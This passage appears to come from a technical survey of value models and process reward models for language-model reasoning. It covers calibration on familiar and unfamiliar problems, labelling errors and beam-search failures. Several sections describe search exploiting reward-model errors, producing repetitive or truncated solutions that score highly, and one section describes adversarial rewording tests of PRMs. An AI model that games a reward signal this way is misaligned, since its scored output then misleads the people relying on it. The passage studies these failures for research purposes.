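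The likely reason is that the problem sets differ in how much their values vary. Li and colleagues measured the same base model's accuracy at 7.4% on AIME 2024 and 54.1% on MATH-500. When almost every attempt fails, almost every value is near zero, and a critic that always outputs a low number has a small error. If the average value is m, a constant estimate of m has a squared error of at most m(1 − m). This bound is 0.07 for AIME and 0.25 for MATH-500. The standard critic's error of 0.052 on AIME may therefore be no better than that of a constant guess.

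Only the comparison between two critics on the same problems is informative. The generative critic's relative advantage is larger on all three new sets than on the familiar one, which suggests that it generalises better. The comparison does not show how much either critic deteriorates, though dividing each error by the variance of the true values in that set would help to measure this. Squared errors also do not show whether the estimates were too high or too low. The experiment changed only the problems and not the policy, so it does not test how accurate a critic remains when training changes the policy.

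### Poor starting values and mixed baselines

A new critic's output layer is untrained, so its first estimates have little to do with success. In *What's Behind PPO's Collapse in Long-CoT?* (2025), Yuan, Yue and colleagues attribute part of PPO's failure on long reasoning to this *initialisation bias*. If λ is below 1, these estimates enter the policy's advantages directly. Their method, VC-PPO, trains the critic to predict the final outcomes of solutions from a frozen policy before it starts updating the policy. VAPO, a later method from an overlapping team, keeps this pretraining and adds length-adaptive λ, looser clipping for tokens that are gaining probability, and an extra loss that trains the policy to imitate correct solutions.

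*T1* (2026), which trains an agent to work in a computer terminal, shows how inaccurate a critic's values can be at the start of training. A critic without pretraining began with an explained variance of −33.6, meaning the variance of its errors was almost 35 times the variance of the rewards it was predicting. Its explained variance was negative in 30 of 58 logged steps. A pretrained critic's explained variance was never negative and settled between 0.71 and 0.86. The two runs also used different tasks, so pretraining may not account for the whole difference.

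Pretraining gives the critic a sensible starting level, but it does not prevent flat value estimates. Li and colleagues trained their PPO critic for 20 batches before the policy changed and still found flat estimates. Shan and colleagues trained standard critics until their error stopped falling, but the policy trained with such a critic finished only about one point above GRPO. In Wang and colleagues' comparison, VAPO scored 2.6 points below PPO with the smaller model and matched it with the larger one. This is weak evidence against VAPO, because the method has many settings and a competing team did the rerun.

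Another option is to rely on the critic only when it has become useful. *EVPO* (2026) reports that the sign of explained variance predicts whether a critic helps or hurts training compared with a constant baseline. This is a weak test, because a critic can pass it by predicting only the difficulty of each problem.

*Le Critique* mixes the two kinds of baseline. Its method, TETHER, uses

(1 − ρ) · (average reward of the other solutions to the problem) + ρ · (critic's estimate).

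The weight ρ starts at zero. After each batch, the method finds the ρ that would have best predicted that batch's rewards and uses a smoothed version of it for the next batch, so the baseline for a batch never depends on that batch's rewards.

TETHER did better than the plain critic on all four sets of tasks. It beat the group average on a mixture of reasoning puzzles and on formal proofs, matched it on predicting the behaviour of programs, and did worse on Sudoku. The plain critic did worst on Sudoku, although it eventually predicted rewards well there, with ρ rising higher than on any other task. *Le Critique* suggests that the critic's poor estimates early in training held the policy back. Mixing protects against poor early estimates, but it cannot distinguish between steps that the critic treats as the same.

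Giving the critic more information can help. In the same study, the largest improvement on any task came in Sudoku, where the critic saw the solved grid and the policy did not. Without the solution, a critic judging a move has to work out whether the partly filled grid can still be completed, which means solving much of the puzzle. The result supports Shan and colleagues' view that some values are hard to compute in a single pass, though it could have been predicted without a complexity theorem.

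Wei and colleagues found that GRPO, which relies on group averages, needs larger batches to match PPO on longer and more complex tasks.

### Which way the errors point

A flat critic makes errors in both directions. Suppose it outputs 0.90 at every prefix of the algebra problem. After the slip, its estimate is 0.81 too high, and after the correct step it is 0.09 too low. The slip happens one time in ten, so the errors average to zero.

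The estimate of 0.90 after the slip is spuriously high, but the critic gives the correct step the same value. Beam search with this critic would therefore choose between the two steps at random. In the Hopper experiments, by contrast, the critic's errors favoured the unfamiliar actions.

The two failures also look different when prefixes are chosen by their estimates instead of their true values. Any imprecise critic will overrate prefixes chosen for their low true value. Overrating harms a search when it affects prefixes chosen for their high estimates. A flat critic can avoid this error entirely. In the example, 90% of the prefixes it scores at 0.90 lead to a correct answer.

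In the 2026 measurements, therefore, critics missed most changes in value, but there was little sign that they systematically overestimated the value of unfamiliar text. The studies could easily have missed such overestimates, however. All four drew their prefixes from responses that a policy had generated in the ordinary way, and none selected prefixes because a critic had scored them highly. Shan and colleagues varied how familiar the problems were but reported only squared errors, which don't show whether an estimate was too high or too low.

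## Calibration tests of process reward models on familiar and unfamiliar problems

The critic studies did not establish whether value estimates for unfamiliar text tend to be too high. Park and colleagues tested this more directly by comparing process reward model (PRM) scores with sampled success rates on familiar and unfamiliar problems and recording whether each score was too high or too low. Most of the error came from overestimates, and for most of the models that wrote solutions, the error was much larger on the unfamiliar problems. But the main PRM they tested had learned to judge whether steps are correct, and a correct step can have a low value, so unfamiliarity may explain only part of the overestimation.

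### Scores and success rates

Park and colleagues tested three 7-billion-parameter PRMs: Zhang and colleagues' Qwen PRM, Math-Shepherd's PRM, and ReasonEval. Six language models wrote the solutions, including R1-Llama-8B and R1-Qwen-7B, which had learned long reasoning from DeepSeek-R1. The familiar problems were MATH500, a set of 500 problems from MATH, and the unfamiliar ones were the 60 problems from the 2024 and 2025 AIME. Each model wrote eight solutions per problem, then eight continuations from the end of every step.

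The table gives each model's success rate with a single solution and the expected calibration error (ECE) of the Qwen PRM's scores:

| Solutions written by | MATH500 success rate | MATH500 ECE | AIME success rate | AIME ECE | AIME ECE after repair |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 22.6% | 0.28 | 0.4% | 0.24 | 0.004 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 46.6% | 0.24 | 2.7% | 0.28 | 0.08 |
| Qwen-2.5-1.5B | 69.7% | 0.16 | 9.3% | 0.40 | 0.09 |
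| Qwen-2.5-7B | 79.9% | 0.10 | 8.9% | 0.35 | 0.10 |
| R1-Llama-8B | 67.3% | 0.13 | 7.8% | 0.48 | 0.08 |
| R1-Qwen-7B | 75.6% | 0.11 | 14.1% | 0.51 | 0.07 |

For R1-Qwen-7B, the error rose from 0.11 on MATH500 to 0.51 on AIME. Overestimates made up 71% of its squared error on MATH500 and 97% on AIME. Eight continuations give a noisy success rate for a single prefix, but the noise mostly averages out within each bin, so it cannot account for an error of 0.51.

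Park and colleagues conclude that overestimation is worst for weak models and hard problems. The pattern for weak models holds on MATH500 but reverses on AIME, where the weakest model has the smallest error and R1-Qwen-7B the largest. If all the errors are overestimates, ECE equals the average score minus the average success rate. On that assumption, the PRM's average score on AIME was about 0.24 for Llama-3.2-1B's prefixes and 0.65 for R1-Qwen-7B's. So the PRM gave the weakest model's work low scores and was most overoptimistic about stronger models' work that still failed to reach the answer.

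Some of this gap might be an artefact. The two R1 models write long solutions. If a length limit cut off continuations that would have succeeded, the models' measured success rates would be too low and the PRM would look more overoptimistic than it was.

### Correct steps with low values

A PRM can have a large calibration error even if it judges every step correctly. Suppose the first five steps of a ten-step solution to a hard problem are correct, and the policy reaches the right answer 10% of the time from each of them. The sixth step contains an error, after which the policy never reaches the right answer. A PRM that judges correctness perfectly would score the first five prefixes 1 and the rest 0. As estimates of the policy's chance of success, the first five scores are each 0.9 too high and the others are exact, so the ECE is 0.45, close to the AIME figure for R1-Qwen-7B.

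Zhang and colleagues built the Qwen PRM to judge steps in this way, not to predict whether a particular model will finish the solution.

The skew towards overestimation on AIME is also partly unavoidable. When almost every success rate is near zero, a score can't be much too low, so even random scores would mostly be overestimates.

Low success rates do not fully explain the size of the error. Llama-3.2-1B solved 22.6% of MATH500 problems and R1-Qwen-7B solved 14.1% of AIME problems, which left similar room for overestimation, but the errors were 0.28 and 0.51 respectively. The comparison is only suggestive because both the problems and the model that wrote the solutions differ. A better test would have people mark the first wrong step in each solution. High scores before that step could arise because a correct step can still be unlikely to lead to a correct answer, while high scores after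 it would be misjudgements.

### Repairing the scores

Park and colleagues fine-tuned each PRM on success rates from 500 MATH training problems. The new output layer predicts three *quantiles*, which are levels that the success rate should fall below 10%, 50% and 90% of the time. For quantile β, output r and success rate p, the loss is

β · max(0, p − r) + (1 − β) · max(0, r − p).

At β = 0.1, the loss penalizes an overestimate nine times as heavily as an equally large underestimate, so the output settles at a value that about nine in ten success rates exceed. At β = 0.5, the penalties are equal and the output is the median, which Park and colleagues used to measure calibration.

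After this fine-tuning, the AIME error for R1-Qwen-7B was 0.07. Simpler corrections such as *temperature scaling*, which makes all of a model's probabilities more or less extreme, did worse on AIME. They apply the same function to every score, so a score of 0.8 changes by the same amount on an AIME problem as on an easy one, whereas fine-tuning lets the correction depend on the text.

These repaired errors are less impressive when compared with those of a model that always predicts zero, which is well calibrated on a test where nearly everything fails. That model's ECE would equal the average success rate. For R1-Qwen-7B, this is about 0.14, so the repaired PRM is clearly better. For Llama-3.1-8B, it is about 0.03, compared with 0.08 for the repaired PRM. For the other four models, the two errors are within about 0.01 of each other.

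Park and colleagues also report a version of ECE that weights every bin equally, however few scores it contains. By this measure, the repaired errors on AIME were between 0.13 and 0.40, so the remaining errors must be concentrated in bins with few scores. If most repaired scores on AIME are low, as the success rates suggest, these are mainly the bins for higher scores, which contain the prefixes that a search would keep. The size of the errors in these bins is uncertain, though, because estimates from small bins are noisy.

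*Distributional Process Reward Models* (Ma, Hadfield-Menell and Greenewald, 2026) reused the released calibration data with the same PRM and found less improvement. For R1-Qwen-7B, the error before repair was 0.19 on MATH500 and 0.77 on AIME. The two studies report different levels of error, but in both it is four to five times as large on AIME as on MATH500. The paper's version of quantile regression, which trains a single linear layer on the PRM's internal activations, lowered the AIME error only to 0.43.

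Ma and colleagues' main method learns all the quantiles together, because separately trained quantiles can cross, so that the 80% level comes out below the 70% level. The method learns a function that maps one probability distribution onto another, using networks whose structure prevents the function from decreasing. Users can then get any quantile without retraining. The AIME error for R1-Qwen-7B was still 0.42, three times the error from always predicting zero. Ma and colleagues list sensitivity to new kinds of problems as a limitation, along with noise in the training targets where success rates are near zero.

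### What overestimation costs an adaptive sampler

Park and colleagues used the scores to decide how many solutions to sample for each problem, up to 64, aiming for a 99% chance of at least one correct solution. Under the sample-size formula from the first section, a single solution is enough whenever the score is 0.99 or higher. With the unrepaired Qwen PRM, the sampler drew an average of 1.04 solutions on MATH500 and 1.25 on AIME.

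On MATH500, R1-Qwen-7B was correct 75.6% of the time with one solution and 86.4% with the best of 64. With the unrepaired scores, the sampler lost almost all of this gain, reaching only 75.7%. With the repaired scores, it reached 85.7% using about 20 solutions per problem. On AIME, the sampler with repaired scores drew about 62 of the 64 solutions, so it saved almost no sampling.

The failure is weak evidence about unfamiliar reasoning, because the sampler scored each problem before the model had written any solution. A problem with no solution steps contains no wrong step, so a judge of correctness should score it near 1. The sampler instead needed a value, the probability that the model would go on to solve the problem. With the unrepaired Math-Shepherd PRM, which was trained on whether continuations succeeded, the sampler drew between 5 and 8 solutions on average.

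Best-of-N only needs a reward model to rank solutions correctly, and a well-calibrated model can still rank them badly. Park and colleagues describe ReasonEval as fairly well calibrated before any recalibration. But when it chose among 64 R1-Qwen-7B solutions to each MATH500 problem, accuracy was 62.8%, well below that of a single random solution. The Qwen PRM chose much better solutions despite being poorly calibrated.

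### How labels create errors

Lightman and colleagues had people label steps by judging the reasoning itself. Labels from continuations depend on what comes after the step and, as *The Weakest Link Tells It All* points out, on the model that writes the continuations. A wrong step can therefore get a positive label because a later step corrects the error or a second error cancels it out.

Right answers with flawed reasoning are common enough to matter. *Beyond Correctness* (2025) used Claude Sonnet 4.6 to look for flaws in the reasoning of a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model. It found flaws in about 26% of the outputs before reinforcement learning. After training, it found flaws in 8% of correct responses with GRPO and 6% with the paper's own method. These rates are approximate because the judge is a language model.

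When a more efficient labelling method is used, one lucky continuation can cause several steps to be mislabelled. *Improve Mathematical Reasoning in Language Models by Automated Process Supervision* (2024) finds the first wrong step by binary search. It samples continuations from the middle of a wrong solution, then searches the second half if any of them reaches the correct answer, or the first half if none does. *An Efficient and Precise Training Data Construction Framework for Process-supervised Reward Model* (2025) describes the usual labelling that follows, in which every step before the first error counts as correct and every later one as incorrect.

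Suppose step 3 of a 16-step solution is wrong, but the policy still reaches the right answer in 10% of continuations from step 8. With eight continuations, at least one succeeds 57% of the time. When one does, the search labels steps 1 to 8 as correct, including the wrong step 3.

Hard problems produce the opposite error as well. If all eight continuations from a correct step fail because the rest of the problem is too difficult, the step gets a negative label. Zhang and colleagues' results fit this explanation. They tested PRMs on ProcessBench, a set of solutions in which people have marked the first wrong step. The table gives the combined accuracy score (F1) by type of label, with the easiest problems on the left:

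| Training labels | GSM8K | MATH | OlympiadBench | Omni-MATH |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Continuations | 74.0 | 47.3 | 19.4 | 19.8 |
| Language-model judge | 60.9 | 49.5 | 39.4 | 36.1 |
| People | 68.2 | 62.6 | 50.7 | 44.3 |

Continuation labels gave the best results on grade-school problems and by far the worst on olympiad problems. The PRM trained on human labels did much better on the harder sets, even though those labels covered only MATH problems. The first two rows give the most informative comparison because they use the same solutions and differ only in how the steps were labelled.

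On Omni-MATH, the PRM trained on continuation labels found the first wrong step in 12% of flawed solutions and passed only 54% of sound ones, so it was often too harsh as well as too lenient. A PRM trained on the original Math-Shepherd data was almost always too lenient, finding the first wrong step in 4% of flawed solutions and passing 95% of sound ones. Labelling by continuations alone therefore does not determine whether a PRM's scores are too high or too low.

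Zhang and colleagues then kept only the solutions for which the continuations and a language-model judge agreed on where the error was, about 40% of the data. Training on these solutions gave much better results than training on the full set with continuation labels, and about the same results as training on the full set with the judge's labels. Before filtering, hard labels (1 if any continuation succeeds) and soft labels (the share that succeed) performed equally well on ProcessBench, but hard labels were much better afterwards. One would expect this on a test of correctness, since a soft label of 0.25 on a correct step penalises it for the difficulty of the rest of the problem. A test of value could favour soft labels.

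### Plausible wrong steps

The difference between correctness and value cannot excuse a PRM that gives high scores to steps that are simply wrong. Agrawal, Chakraborty and colleagues (2026), in *The Hidden Bias of Process Reward Models*, examined such errors on PRMBench, a benchmark of individual reasoning steps. A PRM accepts a step if its score is above a threshold:

| Model | Correct steps accepted | Wrong steps accepted |
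|---|---|---|
| Qwen PRM | 95.4% | 69.3% |
| ReasonEval | 95.5% | 78.8% |
| ThinkPRM | 83.3% | 49.1% |
| GenPRM | 52.3% | 26.1% |
| GPT-4o | 82.9% | 41.8% |
| PRISM (their method) | 87.3% | 47.1% |

The Qwen PRM accepted more than two thirds of the wrong steps. GenPRM accepted far fewer but rejected almost half of the correct ones.

Agrawal and colleagues trace the problem partly to imbalance in the training data. In the human-labelled data from Lightman and colleagues, 73.1% of steps are correct, but only 14.2% of solutions are. A PRM that cannot tell whether a step is right minimises its average loss by outputting about 0.73, above a threshold of 0.5. If PRMs fall back on this base rate for unfamiliar steps, those steps would get fairly high scores even without the runaway extrapolation seen in the Hopper robot experiments. This is a hypothesis, because PRMBench results do not show how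 familiar each step was to the PRM.

PRISM trains on pairs of next steps for the same prefix, one right and one wrong. Its loss is −log σ(r₊ − r₋), where σ is the logistic function and r₊ and r₋ are the scores of the right and wrong steps. To get more wrong steps without new labels, it takes a later step from the same solution and treats it as wrong at the current position. For example, writing the root of a quadratic equation before the simplification would count as wrong. This also teaches the PRM to penalise skipping steps, even though skipping them may not lower the policy's chance of success.

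The comparison format mattered more than the extra data. Adding similar data to ordinary training lowered the acceptance rate for wrong steps only to 67.0%, while a small set of pairs alone lowered it to 61.1%. PRISM also had a better trade-off between the two kinds of error across thresholds, so its gains did not come only from a stricter cut-off. But its loss depends only on the difference between two scores, so it does not train the scores to match success probabilities. PRISM should therefore improve ranking more reliably than calibration.

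Agrawal and colleagues argue that accepting wrong solutions is worse than rejecting right ones. In their model of best-of-N, a judge accepts or rejects each complete solution and the system picks randomly among those accepted. If a share p of solutions is correct and the judge accepts every correct solution and a share α of wrong ones, accuracy with unlimited samples approaches

p / (p + (1 − p)α).

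With p = 0.2 and α = 0.1, the limit is 71%. If the judge never accepts a wrong solution, accuracy approaches 100% even if it rejects many correct ones. Those rejections only make the search slower.

But rejecting correct solutions is harmless in the limit only when α is zero. If the judge in the example also rejects half of the correct solutions, the limit falls from 71% to 56%. The result also applies only to best-of-N, because beam search cannot return to a correct prefix it has discarded.

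### PRMs that predict their own reliability

As the theory section explained, discounting unreliable scores can improve a search only if the system can identify which scores are unreliable. *Process Rewards with Learned Reliability* trains a PRM called BetaPRM to predict which ones are. For each prefix, the model outputs an estimated success probability μ and a concentration κ, which together define a probability distribution over the prefix's true value. Its standard deviation is √(μ(1 − μ)/(κ + 1)). With μ = 0.75, the standard deviation is 0.25 if κ is 2 and 0.05 if κ is 74.

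The training data record how many of 16 continuations from each prefix succeeded. An ordinary PRM would treat 12 successes as a target of exactly 0.75, even though another 16 continuations might produce 10 or 14 successes. BetaPRM is instead trained to assign a high probability to the observed count. A high κ, which expresses confidence in the prediction, is rewarded when the count is close to the prediction and heavily penalised when it is far off. Training therefore favours confidence only on the kinds of prefix that the model predicts well.

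The paper tested this on four sets of reasoning problems with images. When BetaPRM chose among 16 solutions and avoided those with many uncertain steps, average accuracy was 1.3 to 3.4 points higher than with an ordinary PRM built on the same base model. An adaptive sampler that stopped once the leading solution was reliably ahead used 17% to 34% fewer tokens than always drawing 16 solutions, and was slightly more accurate. Replacing the learned reliability, κ, with a formula based only on an ordinary PRM's score lowered accuracy in all eight comparisons, by 0.7 to 3.6 points, so κ seems to carry information beyond that score.

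These selection tests used candidate solutions from only one model. They measured how accurately the best solution was chosen, not whether κ falls on unfamiliar reasoning. Because the same network produces μ and κ, it could give a wrong μ together with a κ that is too high. A direct test would compare κ with the size of the error in μ on problems that were not in the training data and on solutions written by models that were not used to generate it.

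### Separating the problem, the generator and the style

AIME problems are both harder and less familiar than MATH problems, so comparing the two sets cannot separate the effects of difficulty and unfamiliarity. Zhu, Zheng and colleagues (2025), in *Retrieval-Augmented Process Reward Model for Generalizable Mathematical Reasoning*, compiled results that help estimate the effect of difficulty. From GSM8K to Omni-MATH, the F1 score of Skywork's PRM for locating errors fell by 50 points, from 70.8 to 21.0. The score of GPT-4o, a general model prompted to judge steps, fell by 26 points, from 79.2 to 53.5. If GPT-4o's drop mostly reflects difficulty, about half of Skywork's drop needs another explanation, and unfamiliarity is an obvious candidate. The score of the Qwen-based PRM trained on human labels fell by only 24 points, which shows no sign of an extra loss.

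Zhu and colleagues also tried to treat unfamiliar questions and unfamiliar steps separately. Their PRM receives similar solved questions, similar individual steps or both as examples before it judges a step. The table shows how much each kind of example alone raised F1:

| Examples given | GSM8K | MATH | OlympiadBench | Omni-MATH |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Similar questions | +9.3 | +3.7 | +4.0 | +3.5 |
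| Similar steps | +1.9 | +1.7 | +3.1 | +5.4 |

The common PRM training sets take their problems from GSM8K and MATH. Similar questions helped most on GSM8K, but the gain should have been smallest on these two sets if the questions worked by making unfamiliar problems more familiar. They probably help for more general reasons. Similar steps helped more on the two sets outside the training data, which fits the familiarity explanation.

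There is less evidence on what happens when the generator changes. *Entropy-Regularized Process Reward Model* (2024) trained reward models on solutions by one Mistral model and used them to choose among solutions by stronger models. The gains were smaller, which the paper attributes to the reward models having learned only the weaker model's behaviour. Stronger models also leave less room for improvement, so the smaller gains are not clear evidence of misjudgement. Agrawal and colleagues found that PRISM's advantage over the Qwen PRM in best-of-N was especially large when a Llama model, rather than a Qwen model, wrote the solutions. This suggests that the Qwen PRM's errors affected selection more when the generator was less familiar.

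Rewording a solution seems to have little effect on its score. In *Reward Under Attack*, Tiwari, Tomar and colleagues (2026) had GPT-4o rephrase solutions or make them more or less wordy without changing the reasoning. The scores from the Qwen PRM and a Skywork PRM changed by less than 0.1 in the vast majority of cases. This doesn't test how the PRMs score unfamiliar reasoning, because the reworded solutions follow the same steps as the originals.

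Changing the number of steps is riskier. *EST-PRM* (2026) added redundant steps that restated or checked earlier work and left the answer unchanged. This shifted the distribution of step scores, and the paper found that different PRMs were vulnerable to different kinds of structural change. The effect on a solution's overall score depends on how the system combines the step scores. If a solution has three steps that score 0.9, 0.9 and 0.3, adding three restatements that score 0.95 each raises the average from 0.70 to 0.83, lowers the product from 0.24 to 0.21, and leaves the minimum at 0.3.

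Tiwari and colleagues also kept each solution intact and replaced the question with an unrelated one. The Skywork PRM's score typically dropped by about 0.8, while the Qwen PRM's usually stayed high. The swap doesn't change the solution's fluency, so fluency cannot explain Skywork's drop, although Tiwari and colleagues suggest that PRMs may mainly detect fluent reasoning. The PRMs' training goals explain the results better, since Skywork's PRM is trained to estimate the chance of success and the Qwen PRM is trained to find the first wrong step. A solution to a different question has almost no chance of ending in the right answer, so the Qwen PRM's high scores are wrong as estimates of value. However, policies rarely answer the wrong question altogether, so a search would seldom encounter this error.

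## Search experiments: what happens when more candidates are scored

The calibration tests scored text that models had generated normally. Search is a harder test because a few badly overrated prefixes can dominate it. *Scaling Flaws of Verifier-Guided Search in Mathematical Reasoning* (Yu, Li and Wang, 2025) compared guided search with plain repeated sampling as both grew larger. Search did much better when each method finished one solution, but usually much worse when each finished 32. Spuriously high values may have caused some of that loss, but search also produces many solutions with the same early steps, which lowers its score on the study's measure of success.

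### One round of search

The experiments used step-level beam search, with a limit of 10 steps on GSM8K and 30 on MATH. In one typical setting, the search held eight prefixes, scored eight possible next steps for each and kept the best eight of the 64 results.

Suppose one of the eight prefixes is the algebra solution that has reached 5x = 2(3x − 7). Of its eight next steps, about seven will expand the bracket correctly and one will contain the error 5x = 6x − 7. The value model has to score the error below the correct steps. Several of the correct steps will state the same equation in slightly different words, and if they all score well, they will fill several of the eight places. The search favors steps that are not duplicates, but this probably does little to keep out rewordings.

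Yu and colleagues built their systems on Mistral 7B and DeepSeekMath 7B. They trained each outcome-supervised value model (OVM) on 50 or 100 solutions per problem, written by the generator it would later guide. The PRMs learned from the public Math-Shepherd data, which contains solutions by other models, so even on familiar problems they scored solutions from a generator they had not been trained on.

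### Early gains and later losses

The study measured coverage, the share of problems for which at least one finished solution is correct. It compared a search that finishes b solutions with b independent samples. Because the search writes eight steps for every one it keeps, it generates roughly eight times as much text. Its early lead is therefore partly due to extra computation, and it later fell behind independent sampling despite using more computation.

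On GSM8K, PRM-guided search beat repeated sampling by more than 20 percentage points when each method finished one solution. It was behind at 16 solutions and trailed by about 5 points at 32, where OVM-guided search trailed by about 10. On MATH, repeated sampling overtook OVM-guided search at four solutions. At 32, it led OVM-guided search by about 20 points and PRM-guided search by nearly 30.

The losses were mostly larger on harder problems. With DeepSeekMath and 32 solutions, the OVM's deficit grew steadily from 3.1 points on the easiest of MATH's five levels to 23.9 on the hardest. The PRM's grew from 11.6 points on Level 1 to 43.8 on Level 4, then fell to 37.8 on Level 5. Yu and colleagues suspect that noise and missing labels in the Math-Shepherd data made the PRMs worse.

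### Withholding a difficulty level

To test unfamiliar problems, Yu and colleagues trained new DeepSeekMath systems without any Level 4 problems, or without any Level 5 problems, and then tested them on the missing level. The table shows how far search was ahead of repeated sampling (+) or behind it (−), in percentage points of coverage:

| Value model | Finished solutions | Level 4 | Level 4, held out | Level 5 | Level 5, held out |
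|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OVM | 1 | +17.7 | +14.1 | +7.0 | +1.2 |
| OVM | 32 | −19.3 | −25.8 | −23.9 | −32.8 |
| PRM | 1 | +13.5 | +8.1 | +2.5 | +5.0 |
| PRM | 32 | −43.8 | −46.1 | −37.8 | −39.1 |

When Level 5 problems were left out of training, the OVM's deficit on that level at 32 solutions grew from 23.9 to 32.8 points, while the PRM's grew only from 37.8 to 39.1. If the 500 test problems were spread evenly over the five levels, the PRM's 1.3-point change would be about one problem. With a single finished solution, the PRM's lead on Level 5 was larger when that level was left out. So the evidence that unfamiliar problems make search worse comes mainly from the OVM.

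Even the OVM result has another possible explanation. The generator was also trained without the missing level, so it probably wrote fewer good steps for those problems, making good steps harder for the search to find. Joo and Klabjan (2026) analyse this effect in *Mitigating Over-Optimization in PRM-Guided Search in Mathematical Reasoning by Optimizing the Guide*, assuming independent, normally distributed score errors. Suppose the true value of workable prefixes is higher than that of dead ones by twice the typical error, and the search keeps the highest-scoring of 64 prefixes. If eight of the 64 are workable, the search keeps a dead one about 7% of the time. If only one is workable, this rises to about 62%, even though the value model is equally accurate in both cases.

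A cleaner test would use the same generator throughout, trained on every level, and withhold Level 5 only from the OVM. Any growth in the deficit would then come from the OVM's unfamiliarity with the problems.

### Workable prefixes that the search discarded

A search can fail because the policy never generates a workable step or because the value model discards one. Yu and colleagues distinguished these causes in OVM-guided searches that scored 64 candidates per round and kept eight. They completed each candidate 4 times on GSM8K and 16 times on MATH, and called it valid if at least one completion reached the right answer. Between 77% and 89% of the failed searches had discarded all their valid candidates at some round. The share was 80.0% for DeepSeekMath on MATH, 84.3% with Level 4 held out and 81.2% with Level 5 held out, so unfamiliarity made little difference.

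These percentages probably overstate how often the OVM misjudged a good prefix. A candidate needs only one success in 16 to count as valid, so some of the 64 will pass by luck. If a problem is so hard that every candidate has a true value of 0.01, at least one of the 64 will almost certainly count as valid. But whichever eight the search keeps, there is a 28% chance that none of them is valid, and the round then counts as a selection failure even though all the candidates were equally good. After five such rounds, the chance of at least one selection failure is about 80%.

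Yu and colleagues also tested the first round alone, raising the number of candidates up to 256 while keeping the number selected fixed. The share of problems with at least one valid candidate rose, as it must, but the share for which the OVM or PRM kept a valid one rose only slightly, levelled off or fell. Random selection would keep a valid candidate equally often however many there were to choose from. Where the share fell, the model was giving its top scores to worse prefixes, or to a less varied set of them, as the pool grew.

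### Lost diversity or exploited errors

Search can beat ordinary sampling when it produces few solutions and lose when it produces many, even if its value model never overestimates on average. Suppose the policy solves a problem 20% of the time, and the value model gives 0.5 to a certain kind of prefix. Half of these prefixes always lead to the right answer and half never do, so the scores are perfectly calibrated but don't distinguish between the two. If the search fills its beam with descendants of one such prefix, a single finished solution is right 50% of the time, compared with 20% for ordinary sampling. With 32 solutions, the chance that at least one is right is still 50% for the search, because all 32 succeed or fail together, compared with 99.9% for independent samples.

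Beam search produces related solutions whatever the scores are. If it keeps eight of 64 candidates at random each round, any two surviving prefixes have a one in nine chance of sharing a parent. After ten rounds, any two finished solutions have about a 69% chance of descending from the same early prefix. A value model that gives similar scores to related prefixes will narrow the search faster.

Yu and colleagues also held the number of finished solutions at eight and raised only the number of candidates per round. Coverage did not improve on MATH or on the held-out Level 5 problems, and sometimes it fell. Fixing the number of finished solutions removes the advantage that repeated sampling gets from finishing more independent ones, but the effect of families remains because a larger pool contains more candidates related to whichever prefix scores highest.

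#### Two repairs that rely less on the scores

Yu and colleagues tried two changes that reduce the influence of the OVM's scores. They tested both on individual rounds, measuring how often the search kept a valid prefix. They did not report results from complete searches with either change.

The first draws candidates at random, favoring those with higher scores. A *temperature* controls how much the scores matter. At a temperature of 10, a candidate with a score of 1 is only about 1.1 times as likely to be drawn as one with a score of 0, so the choice is almost uniform. At this setting, the method kept a valid prefix more often than taking the top eight did, by 1.6 points on GSM8K, 6.1 on MATH and 11.2 on each of the held-out levels. At a temperature of 0.1, where scores matter much more, the gains on MATH and the held-out levels were smaller, at 2.8 to 8.7 points.

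Ignoring the OVM almost completely improved results, most of all on unfamiliar problems. But a set of eight prefixes passes this measure if at least one is valid, which favours varied sets. In the calibrated example above, eight prefixes from different families would also beat eight from the top-scoring family.

The second repair completes each candidate once and has the same OVM score the finished solution. Using only the new score raised the rate by 1.7 points on MATH, 6.0 on held-out Level 4 and 2.5 on held-out Level 5. Averaging the two scores equally did worse and slightly reduced the rate on MATH. The repair does not check the completed answer against the correct one, so the gain must come from the OVM scoring finished solutions more accurately than unfinished ones.

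#### Repairing diversity and scores separately

In *Don't Get Lost in the Trees*, Wang, Song and colleagues (2025) changed one factor at a time to get a better idea of what each contributed. They tested four search algorithms on GSM8K, on a set of altered GSM8K problems called GSM-Plus, and on MATH. To reduce repetition, they merged steps with the same meaning, such as "3+4=7" and "4+3=7". To reduce score errors, they averaged several value models and trained them on targets that mix final outcomes with later value estimates.

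Better scores improved accuracy more than merging did in all twelve comparisons, with average gains of 1.4 and 0.4 points. This suggests that errors in the scores were lowering accuracy, although averaging several models to get better scores also adds computation at each step. The main benefit of merging was speed. With best-first search, which always extends the highest-scoring unfinished prefix, merging cut the text generated per GSM8K problem from about 2,470 tokens to 880.

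The study also found that scores for different correct solutions to the same problem varied widely, especially on hard problems. A finished, correct solution has a value of 1, so almost all of this variation is error. Much of the error must come from scores that are too low, which make a search abandon good work.

Joo and Klabjan propose a method that keeps the PRM's scores but changes how the search selects prefixes. It balances high scores against similarity, so that one family of similar prefixes cannot take every place. This improved PRM-guided search by 17% to 35% on average and beat the other methods in 14 of 16 settings. Selecting a varied set therefore helps, but the result doesn't show whether it helps by reducing repetition or by protecting the search when the PRM overrates a whole family.

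Another approach is to drop steps that the policy rarely writes. In *Provable Test-Time Scaling for Beam Search in LLM Reasoning*, He, Cheng and colleagues (2026) prove that rare candidates can crowd out the correct prefix, which the search then cannot recover, and that filtering them reduces the number of samples needed. They score partial solutions with the policy's own probabilities, not a value model. The filter resembles Fujimoto and colleagues' remedy for robots, which was to stay close to familiar actions. It has a similar drawback, since it works only if the right solution consists of steps that the policy is fairly likely to write.

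### Signs of overuse at large budgets

Snell, Lee and colleagues had earlier compared beam search with best-of-N in *Scaling LLM Test-Time Compute Optimally* (2024), at equal budgets of up to 256 solutions. They used Google's PaLM 2 on MATH, with a PRM trained on sampled continuations, so its scores were meant as values. Each method added up the scores of all solutions that gave the same answer and returned the answer with the highest total. Beam search did much better than best-of-N at small budgets and often worse at large ones.

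Snell and colleagues sorted the problems into five groups by how often the policy solved them. On the two easiest groups, beam search became less accurate as its budget grew, while best-of-N did not. On the next two, beam search consistently beat best-of-N, and on the hardest, neither method made much progress. Some solutions found by search ended in repetitive steps that added nothing, and others consisted of only one or two steps. Snell and colleagues take these as signs that the search was exploiting the PRM.

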